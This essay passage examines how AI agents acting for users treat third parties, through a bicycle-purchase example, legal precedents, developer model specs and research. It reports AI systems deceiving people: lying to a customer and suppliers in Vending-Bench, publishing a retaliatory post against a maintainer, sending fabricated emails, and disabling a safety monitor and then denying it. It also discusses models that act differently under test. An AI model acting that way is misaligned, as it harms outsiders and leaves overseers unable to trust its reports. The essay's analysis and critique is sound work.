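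404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt telling the AI to profile users said they had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The prompt also told the AI not to worry about ethics or privacy. The users had agreed to neither the profiling nor the use of their data. Like a human assistant whom Dana tells that the rival seller is real, the AI was acting on a false statement from the people instructing it, and that statement did not replace the users' consent.

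### The researchers' defence

The Zurich team's defence had some merit. People on the forum ask strangers to change their minds, so in a sense they had invited the comments. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it went up. The team also argued that telling people would have made the study impossible. In a reply quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), it wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test. If propagandists can secretly use AI on a forum, it is worth knowing how well that works.

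But the invitation didn't cover this. The forum had a rule against undisclosed AI comments, much as Omar might write "no bots" in his advert. People who ask for a counterargument based on a trauma counsellor's experience also need the counsellor to be real. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. This team hadn't asked, the moderator said, and had actively manipulated members, which was "a line we cannot accept being crossed". The team may have expected a refusal, but that would hardly justify not asking.

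Even if the moderators had made an exception to the forum's rules, they couldn't have consented on each member's behalf to a stranger's software guessing that member's ethnicity.

Later studies suggest that researchers can obtain consent while still withholding some information from participants. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the researchers obtained informed consent at the start and told participants that they might be exposed to persuasive information. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also consented first, and learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. All participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) consented too.

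The Zurich draft objects that paid volunteers know someone is watching them, so they may behave differently. That is true, so asking for consent may make a study less realistic. But an independent board should weigh how much realism is lost, and Zurich's board had done so.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules fully, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice wasn't binding. The draft nevertheless says the committee had approved the study. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

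The team contacted the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the study, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first said that the study gave important insights at minimal risk and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The researchers initially refused to apologise or withhold the work, but later apologised and withheld it, as Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) and The Atlantic report.

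### Private investigators and other people's records

Private investigators used to get someone's bank balance or phone records by ringing the bank or phone company and pretending to be the customer, a practice called *pretexting*. The client might have had a good reason for wanting the records, such as finding a debtor's money.

The US Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it illegal to obtain customer information from a financial institution by false pretences. The ban covers lies to the institution and to the customer. It also applies to anyone, including a client, who asks someone else to obtain the information knowing that they will use deception. Licensed investigators collecting child support are exempt, but only if a court has authorised it.

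Congress took longer to protect phone records. In 2006, the computer company Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out which of its directors was talking to the press, and its investigators obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. The chair of the board, Patricia Dunn, resigned, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a case with California. Congress then passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, signed in January 2007. The Act makes obtaining phone records by fraud a federal crime and forbids buying or receiving them without authorisation from the *customer*, the person the records are about.

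A client's wishes can't settle what a professional may do to an outsider. In 1999, Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet investigation company, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. A subcontractor called Boyer, lied about who was calling, and got the address. Youens went there and killed her. In 2003, the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators owe a duty of reasonable care to the people whose information they sell, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks. It added that someone who gets a work address through a pretext call and sells it may be liable under the state's consumer protection law.

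American pretexting laws would forbid Dana's agent from ringing Omar's bank and claiming to be Omar. These laws mostly protect records held by particular kinds of company, such as banks, so they wouldn't forbid a friendly message to Lee, even though flatmates often know just as much.

Some people think investigators should sometimes be allowed to pretend. Civil rights groups, for example, send pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat, because a landlord who lies to one of them would be unlikely to do so if the test were announced. In 2000, Oregon's Supreme Court disciplined a lawyer who had posed as a chiropractor on the telephone while looking into a suspected fraud, and refused to make an exception for good causes. After protests from prosecutors and others, the state changed its rule to let lawyers advise on or supervise lawful covert investigations when they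 believe in good faith that there is a reasonable possibility of unlawful activity. Even this permission came from a public rule, and a client who only wanted a cheaper bicycle wouldn't meet its conditions.

### What the bicycle agent lacks

In all three professions, clients or sponsors may choose the goal, but they can't decide alone what outsiders have to put up with. That requires the agreement of the outsider or someone who represents them, or a rule or decision from a body that isn't working for the client. The Zurich experiment shows that such a body can achieve little if people are free to ignore it.

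A professional who breaks her profession's rules also risks her own career. Dana's lawyer may refuse to invent the seller because she is honest, or because Omar could report her to the state bar. An AI agent has no licence to lose, though its developer can retrain or restrict it. But the developer's customers are the buyers, and they may not complain if the agent gets them bicycles at unfairly low prices.

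Omar can't complain about the agent unless he knows it exists. Lawyers normally sign their letters, and Rule 4.3 requires Dana's lawyer to correct Omar if he misunderstands the lawyer's role. Researchers who deceive their subjects normally have to tell them afterwards. Dana's instruction doesn't require her agent to correct Omar's mistake or to tell him afterwards.

An agent could be easier to supervise than a professional in one respect. Muse keeps a full log of what it does, whereas a disciplinary board investigating a lawyer's phone call may have to rely on two people's memories. But the log is for the user. When Usman wanted to complain about his wasted evening, his only sanction was a bad rating, which he gave to Robb.

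## What are AI agents told about third parties, and how do they behave?

An AI agent gets most of its rules about third parties from its developer, whereas a lawyer gets hers from a court or bar association. The developer trains the underlying model to match a description of how it should behave. Some developers publish that description, so anyone can look up what an agent is supposed to do when its user wants something that would harm a third party.

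OpenAI arranged the guidance in the 29 October 2026 version of its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Who can give an AI agent orders?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every rule a level of authority, and the levels differ in who can lift the rule.

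| Level of the rule | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | A company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The user or that company, by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The same people, even by implication |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

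Omar isn't in the table. Under the 2025 version, text that reaches the model through a tool, such as a web page or an incoming message, has no authority by default. If Omar writes "please stop messaging me", his request would normally reach Dana's agent through a tool, so the agent has no general duty to obey it.

There is a good reason for this: an agent that obeyed whatever it read would obey Omar if he wrote "ignore your limit and offer £280". Mowshowitz identifies manipulation by third parties as one of the three sources of risk in the new version. But a seller who asks to be left alone isn't trying to take over the buyer's software. The agent can treat his request as a fact about what he wants, and other rules must then determine whether that fact matters.

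### Permission to deceive

OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working for a client within an agreed scope. The agent may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs, and it should try to minimise disruption.

Under the rules, agents should prefer approaches that are minimally disruptive to "non-users", must not message a user's peer uninvited, and need explicit authorisation to deceive anyone. The invitation presumably comes from the user. If so, the messaging rule saves Dana from embarrassment in front of her colleagues but doesn't protect Lee, because Dana asked her agent to contact Lee.

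Authorisation to deceive must also come from someone in the chain of command. Omar isn't in it, and he could hardly authorise a particular lie and still believe it. So the rule requires Dana's permission, even though the agent owes Omar the duty not to deceive him.

The rule is still useful. "As cheaply as you can" doesn't explicitly authorise a lie, so an agent that followed the rule wouldn't invent a rival seller unless Dana told it to. Some people in her position wouldn't give that instruction.

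The October 2026 version similarly requires an agent to have explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that affect other people badly in ways that go beyond social norms, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

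The new value of care is the most promising part of the Model Spec for third parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The norms of second-hand selling would probably rule out rescheduling a viewing four times. They give less guidance on bluffing, because buyers and sellers disagree about which bluffs are acceptable.

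### When the user can waive the truth

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override. This makes sense when the user reads the answer herself. If she asks a model to argue that the Earth is flat, she knows the answer won't be truthful, and she has waived a protection that was hers.

It makes much less sense when somebody else will read the answer. If Dana tells an agent to send Omar a false message, she gives up nothing, because she already knows there is no other seller.

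OpenAI argues that models should defer to users because it doesn't want to train them to choose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, which would mean the company was "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is reasonable when a user wants political arguments or a business plan for a tobacco company, but an agent can avoid telling Omar something false without having a view about what is good for society.

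Some root-level rules might protect Omar anyway. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now emphasises "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" when explaining what the root level is for. If inventing a seller amounts to fraud, the agent should refuse to do it even when directly ordered to. But it would have to judge when bargaining talk becomes fraud, which even courts find hard. The agent's question to Lee is an even harder case, because the agent is collecting private information rather than exposing it, and asking may be perfectly legal.

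The new version also tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This resembles the rule that forbids lawyers from breaking professional rules through other people. Dana's agent couldn't use a second program to send Omar a message that the agent itself wasn't allowed to send.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. An example that would help Omar is one in which a user explicitly asks for a lie that is probably legal, would save her £30, and would mislead someone who isn't in the conversation.

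### Anthropic's rule about the other party

Anthropic addresses this situation more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which tells Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing that party's interests. The constitution also lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a conscientious professional.

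Under these standards, an agent built on Claude could open at £180, keep Dana's limit private and refuse to go above £205. It couldn't invent another seller, even if Dana told it to. The constitution is close to the lawyers' rule on truthfulness but stricter, since Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies.

But it doesn't make the agent ask Omar before questioning Lee. Whether the agent asks Lee about the rent depends on what Claude takes "considerate" to mean. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Character may guide an agent better in cases nobody foresaw, but Omar could more easily show that an agent had broken a rule than that it had been inconsiderate.

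Both companies' documents describe how they want their models to behave, so they can't show how agents treat people in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which it usually writes to be up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or fail to carry over to new situations.

### Cheating through a machine

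The best-known experiments on delegated dishonesty are in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and reported the result. Higher numbers paid more, so someone who saw a two could earn extra by reporting a six.

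Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

- With explicit rules, participants specified what the machine should report for each number. About three quarters were honest.
- With training data, they chose which examples of honest or dishonest reporting the machine would learn from. About half were honest.
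- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. Only about one in seven chose full honesty.

People who would never write "when you see a two, report a six" were apparently comfortable turning a dial towards profit, which let them ask for the money without specifying the lie. Dana's "as cheaply as you can" works the same way, though she may well not be thinking about lying when she writes it.

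These results support OpenAI's demand for explicit authorisation, even though the authorisation comes from the wrong person. An agent that won't lie without an explicit order makes its user behave more like the participants who had to write rules. Those participants cheated less than the ones who used the dial, but more than the ones who reported their own rolls.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave the instructions to human agents and to language models. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the human agents complied well under half the time, while the models complied in a clear majority of cases, and some nearly always did.

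Warnings against cheating reduced it but usually didn't eliminate it. General reminders about ethics had less effect than a specific prohibition on misreporting placed next to the user's request. A developer can't easily write a prohibition for every task in advance, and a user who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add one.

The study is limited as evidence about Omar's case because the money came from the researchers and the models are old. People might be more reluctant to cheat Omar, who has just sent them photographs of his bicycle. Newer models may also refuse more often than those tested, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The finding about the dial should hold for longer, because it concerns the people giving the instructions.

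### What bargaining tests measure

Researchers who test a bargaining agent have to decide what counts as doing well, and the sale of Omar's bicycle shows how much that choice matters.

| Measure | Honest haggling, £240 | Real rival offer, £210 | Invented rival offer, £210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's gain | £40 | £70 | £70 |
| Combined gain | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| Smaller gain divided by larger | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
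| False statements Omar believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lie raises the agent's score on a test that measures only the principal's gain, and doesn't affect its score on a test that measures the combined gain. A measure of fairness would show that Omar did badly, but an honest offer at the same price would get the same score. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check what the agent said against the facts. None of these four measures would register the question to Lee, so that would need a separate count.

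The testing company Andon Labs gave an example in February 2026 with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which is also its score. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of about $8,000.

Andon Labs found in the transcripts that the model had told a customer her refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it. The model had also misled suppliers about its loyalty to them and about the prices it could get elsewhere, much as Dana's agent misleads Omar. The unpaid refund was scored as a success. No real customer lost anything, and there were signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it may have regarded the lies as moves in a game. The instruction was also unusually ruthless, but it differs from "as cheaply as you can" mainly in degree.

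Some tests measure how often models lie. In *AI-LieDar* (2024), Zhe Su and colleagues gave models goals that conflicted with honesty, such as selling a car with a known fault, and had them talk to simulated people. They scored truthfulness separately from success, and every model they tested was truthful less than half the time. Some models still lied when instructed to be truthful. These models are several generations older than GPT-6, so the result is weak evidence about the agents people use today.

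In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou looked at where such behaviour might come from. They trained two small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The training favoured whatever pitches worked, including some deceptive ones, much as the developer rewards its agent for low prices without asking how it gets them.

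In Project Deal, an experiment Anthropic described in 2026, 69 of its employees let Claude bargain for them to buy and sell belongings in an office marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got prices two or three dollars better on average, on items that mostly cost less than $20.

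People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, so they didn't notice that they were worse off. Their loss showed up in the prices but wouldn't have shown up in a questionnaire. Unlike Omar, the participants had agreed to take part and knew that software was bargaining on both sides.

### Unwanted kindness and a published attack

AI Village is a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives a group of AI agents computers, email accounts and shared goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the records of his published code and sent him an effusive message. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

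The message included a notice that an AI had written it, so Pike wasn't deceived about that, and it took perhaps a minute of his time. But he objected to receiving it at all, and a notice inside a message can't help someone who didn't want the message. He had published code without inviting strangers' software to search it for his address.

An earlier episode was less benign. Sage reported in late 2025 that the Village's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and that most contained errors or falsehoods. Many never reached anyone because the agents had made up the addresses. After Pike's complaint, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, a sensible instruction that they could have given before Christmas.

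In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project reserved such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and protecting his own position. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh described the experience in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

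The anonymous owner later came forward and denied ordering the attack on the volunteer. But the owner had given the agent a personality that included strong opinions and a refusal to back down, had usually told it to answer people itself instead of asking, and had never told it when to stop. If this account is true, the owner resembles the Dana who doesn't care how her agent gets its prices.

Shambaugh had done nothing except refuse. Omar's main protection against Dana's agent is that he can turn down its offers, and that protection is weaker if an agent might respond by damaging his reputation.

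The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had deceived real people.

### From tests to ordinary use

None of this evidence shows how common such behavior is in ordinary use. The public incidents reached the news because the people affected were angry, could tell that software was involved and had an audience. Pike and Shambaugh are well known among programmers, and Usman's wasted evening became public because the seller posted screenshots. A seller who believes an agent's false claim about a rival bicycle has no reason to complain, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to become known.

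We also can't tell from reported incidents how common they are, because we don't know how many tasks agents carry out in total. Three hundred emails in two weeks is a lot for a few agents, but their operators had given them unusual freedom. Most people who ask an agent to book a table probably get the booking, and nobody reports those cases.

Laboratory tests can show how often a model misbehaves, because the number of trials is known, but its behaviour in a test may differ from its behaviour in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be checking, or worse because it thinks nobody real will be hurt. OpenAI's new Spec tells the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's reason is that tests measure safety properly only if the model behaves consistently in training,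 evaluation and use.

OpenAI also has a small set of test scenarios for compliance with the Spec, designed to cover as many of its statements as possible. These tests can show whether a model follows the rule on deception, but not how often users authorise deception or whether the rule requires permission from the right person.

A better estimate would come from checking many real conversations. Suppose an agent invents a rival offer in one negotiation out of every 1,000. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no such lie is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 74% for 300 conversations. A 95% chance of finding at least one lie would require about 3,000. At that rate, an agent that handled a million negotiations would tell the lie about 1,000 times.

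Reading the conversation isn't enough either, because "Another seller wants £210" looks the same whether or not the seller exists. The reader would also need to see what the agent had found before it wrote that. Asking the agent may not help. According to Constantin, about a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a program monitoring it for safety and later denied it. The developer, and perhaps Dana, have the records that could show what the agent had found, but Omar has no copy and no reason to ask for one.

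## Which laws and designs give the third party a say?

If Omar lived in the United States, Dana's agent would need his consent to call his mobile in a synthetic voice, and Dana couldn't give it for him. A few laws already require the third party's consent in this way. Others only require the agent's side to tell people that they are dealing with software, and much of what agents do to third parties falls under neither kind of law.

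### Calls in an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called, except in emergencies. That person can sue for a fixed $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so even small losses are worth suing over.

Congress wrote the Act with recorded sales pitches in mind. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. On that reading, an AI agent that phones someone to negotiate a price needs the same consent as a recorded advert.

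The FCC's ruling now carries less weight because of *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted faxes. The Supreme Court held that judges hearing private lawsuits under the Act must interpret it themselves, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view but no duty to follow it. Companies that use AI callers can therefore argue that Congress never meant the Act to cover a program that listens and answers. They would probably lose, since a synthesised voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Other FCC interpretations look less secure. Within weeks of the decision, federal judges in Illinois and Oregon disagreed about whether a text message is a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions.

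It is also unclear what counts as consent. The FCC said in 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. If Omar puts his number in the advert, Dana can argue that he has agreed to a call from her agent. This again raises the question of whether an invitation to buyers covers software. The argument would be much weaker for an agent's call to Lee's mobile, because Lee hasn't advertised anything.

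The rule also requires people who can't speak to get consent before calling with a synthetic voice. In 2024, the FCC proposed an exemption for callers with speech or hearing disabilities. The ban on artificial voices doesn't apply to typed messages, which Muse used to deal with Usman.

### Recording the other side

US federal law generally lets anyone record a conversation they are part of. Roughly a dozen states are stricter. California, for example, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before it is recorded, and people recorded without it can sue for $5,000 per violation.

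AI note-takers, which join online meetings and transcribe them, have been challenged under these laws. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, sued Otter.ai, which makes one of the best-known note-takers. He alleged that Otter's software recorded a Zoom meeting he attended, that the company used such recordings to train its models, and that it left its account holders to get everyone else's permission. At the end of 2025 the case was still at an early stage and the allegations were unproven.

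A judge ruled against the software company in a similar case, *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). People who had phoned the customer service lines of Verizon and other businesses complained that Google's AI had listened in. The businesses had agreed to this, since they were using Google's product. The judge let the callers' claims go ahead because Google was capable of using what it heard for its own purposes, and so could count as an outsider to the call. The judge didn't decide whether Google had broken the law, but treated the callers' consent as separate from the businesses' consent.

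If Dana's agent phones Lee in California and records a confidential conversation, Dana's consent is not enough. Announcing the recording might be enough, because the California Supreme Court has said that a business can comply by telling callers at the start that it is recording. Lee can then hang up, and staying on the line counts as agreement. Omar gets no say, even if the whole conversation is about him, because he isn't part of it.

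### The customer says yes and the shop says no

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an account holder had given an AI agent permission and the site owner had refused it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, which includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to attach the label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

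In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and barred the Assistant from the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes from the ruling that AI agents may break the law if they keep entering accounts on a website that prohibits it, even with the user's permission.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, but it didn't hold that the customer *can* consent for the shop. It asked who had entered Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court took that to mean a person, whereas the Assistant is a tool. The court also looked at how the tool works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains:

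1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the customer's browser is showing.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The customer's browser carries them out.

Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the customer was the one who gained access, with Perplexity's help. The result might be different for an agent that contacts a site directly from its developer's servers, or for one that its developer controls more closely.

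On this reasoning, the customer is just using a tool and still needs Amazon's permission to be on the site. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon may regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also quotes them as insisting that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then switched from hacking law to contract law in an amended complaint of 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The night before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.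 In a popup, Amazon told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Contract law may well serve Amazon better than the anti-hacking law. Ropes & Gray point to LinkedIn, which failed to use the anti-hacking law to stop the company hiQ from copying its public pages. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction in LinkedIn's favour.

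Amazon has a say because it has a contract with every customer and engineers who can detect and block an agent. Omar has no such contract or engineers. If he writes "no bots" in his advert, people who read it haven't agreed to anything, and he can't tell whether they comply. Even Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.

### Being told without being asked

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which mainly concern the rules for high-risk systems, didn't change that date.

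The duty falls on the provider, so Dana can't waive it. If she told her agent to keep quiet about being software and a European seller mistook it for her, the provider would seem to have broken the rule. A buyer like Usman who lived in Europe should have known from the first message that software was writing to him, but he would not necessarily have known that nobody was at home.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law might cover a seller who received a false claim about a rival bicycle from an undisclosed bot, but somebody would have to prove the intent to mislead. The law defines a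 bot as an account whose posts and actions are all, or substantially all, automated. Robb's Facebook account might not qualify, because it was presumably his own for years before Muse used it for a day.

Omar learns from a notice that he is dealing with software, so he can check its claims, ask for Dana or stop replying. But the agent has already used some of his attention by the time he reads the notice, and it may carry on without waiting for his answer, leaving him to object if he wants it to stop. If consent is required, the agent has to ask him, and it has to stop if he does nothing.

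However, a person who has consented may still not know what is happening when it matters. Someone who agreed to automated calls when she opened an account two years ago may answer one today and think the voice is human. A sentence at the start of the call saying that it is automated would correct her mistake.

| Law | What the agent's side must do | If the third party says nothing |
|---|---|---|
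| TCPA, artificial voices | Get the consent of the person called | No call |
| California's recording law | Get the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation | No recording, though staying on the line after an announcement can count as consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The agent may continue |
| California's bot law | Not hide the bot in order to deceive people into a sale or vote | The bot may continue |

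None of these laws gives a say to someone who is only being discussed. Under Article 50(1), Lee would learn that software was asking about the rent, but nobody would have to tell Omar anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets personal data from someone else normally has to tell the person concerned within a month and say where the data came from. But the regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably covers a woman buying herself a bicycle, though not necessarily the company whose software she uses. Even if the company had to notify Omar, he would have sold the bicycle well before the month was up.

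### Announcing, refusing and opting out

Developers can give third parties more of a say than the law requires. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that booked a haircut by telephone in a convincingly human voice without revealing that it was a program. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. When Google made AI calls to businesses available to all US users of its search engine in July 2025, each call began with an announcement that an automated system was calling from Google on behalf of a customer. Businesses could turn the calls off in their Google profiles.

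That announcement contains roughly what Omar needs to know, namely that the caller is software and works for the other side. The opt-out would help him less, because it is a setting for businesses and he is a private individual. It also binds only Google, so a hairdresser who wants no calls from software has to find and change a similar setting at every company that makes an agent, including the ones she has never heard of.

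Opt-outs also let a developer start before anybody has agreed. In explaining its objection to Comet, Amazon says that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. This is a good principle, but in January 2026 small retailers complained that, without asking them, Amazon was listing their products and offering to have its own agent buy them from the retailers' websites. Amazon replied that they could opt out by email.

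A shared list would save people from refusing one company at a time. Since 2003, the US has had a national register for people who don't want telemarketing calls. For second-hand sales, the marketplace is the natural place for such a list. Omar could tick "people only", "agents welcome" or "one message per agent" when he posts his advert, and every agent could read his choice before writing. He would have to decide only once, rather than separately for each of the 200 buyers' agents that might otherwise write to him.

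Being able to reach a human is a different protection, and it might have been the most useful one in Toronto. At 9:15 Usman wanted somebody to open the door, and he had no wish to refuse anything. If replying "human" had rung Robb's phone, Robb could have said straight away that he was out, and Usman would have waited a few minutes instead of twenty-three.

### A complaint needs something to point to

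Few developers describe a way for outsiders to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, all dated 2020 or later: 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that could do more than produce a single reply, show at least one mechanism between the model and the world, such as a tool or a permission, and contain enough detail to assess at least two such functions.

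They recorded whether each of the 63 documents clearly described various controls. Tools were clearly described in 40 documents, records of what the agent did in 37, a pause before a consequential action in 6, and a way to undo or repair the damage in 2. Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described how somebody could challenge an action and get it reviewed, and that document was about the design of contestable AI in general, not about an agent. So at most one of the 30 documents that clearly described effects on third parties also clearly described a way to contest them, and none of the research papers did.

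Shi and DiFranzo found that visible effects on outsiders "rarely produced notice", a reference number for the action, or a way to challenge it, though they didn't count notices to third parties separately.

These figures can't show how often real products lack such controls. The researchers chose detailed documents, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did the main coding, with no independent second coder to measure agreement. A company may also handle complaints well without mentioning it in a technical paper. Another 28 documents partially described a challenge route, for example by mentioning feedback without saying who would review it. Still, even in documents chosen for their detail about how agents work, a third party would hardly ever have found out where to take a complaint.

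Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving affected people a short record of their own. It would identify the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. Usman's record might have read: "Automated message sent for the account holder at 9:27 pm. To report a problem, quote this number." He wouldn't need to see Robb's instructions or the rest of the log.

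A record like this has to last long enough for people to discover what happened to them, which could take weeks in the case of a lie about a rival seller. But keeping more information for longer has its own risks, because a log that could prove what the agent asked Lee would also preserve Lee's answer about Omar's rent. The researchers recommend limiting who can see each part and how long the company keeps it. That seems sensible, though Omar might prefer that nobody had collected the answer at all.

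### Too many requests

If everyone is given a say, people may stop reading what they are asked. Most people who have used the web in Europe have clicked "accept" on a cookie notice just to get rid of it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can produce "habituation, fatigue, and superficial consent". They are writing mainly about users, who at least get something in return. If 200 agents each asked Omar for permission to write to him, the requests would be as much of a nuisance as the messages.

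They would ask only before steps that are consequential or hard to reverse, and show the person exactly what will happen. A request that comes after the agent has sent the message or made the payment "records consent too late". In the bicycle example, the agent would have very few questions to ask. Omar's advert already covers a first message and an offer, and a marketplace setting can control how many agents write to him. Moving the viewing needs his agreement, so the agent should ask him, preferably once and with a choice of times. It shouldn't ask for permission to lie about a rival seller, because it can choose not to lie.

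Even asking for consent can harm the person asked. Suppose Dana's agent asks Omar whether it may talk to Lee about Omar's finances. Suppose 30 in every 100 sellers are short of money, and that 90% of those sellers and half of the others would refuse. Then 27 sellers who are short of money and 35 who aren't would refuse. If Omar refuses, the probability that he is short of money rises from 30% to about 44% (27 out of 62). If he agrees, it falls to about 8% (3 out of 38). Either way, he reveals something about his finances. A rule that agents don't ask about a seller's finances unless the seller brings them up would protect him better than a request for consent.

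### The price of saying no

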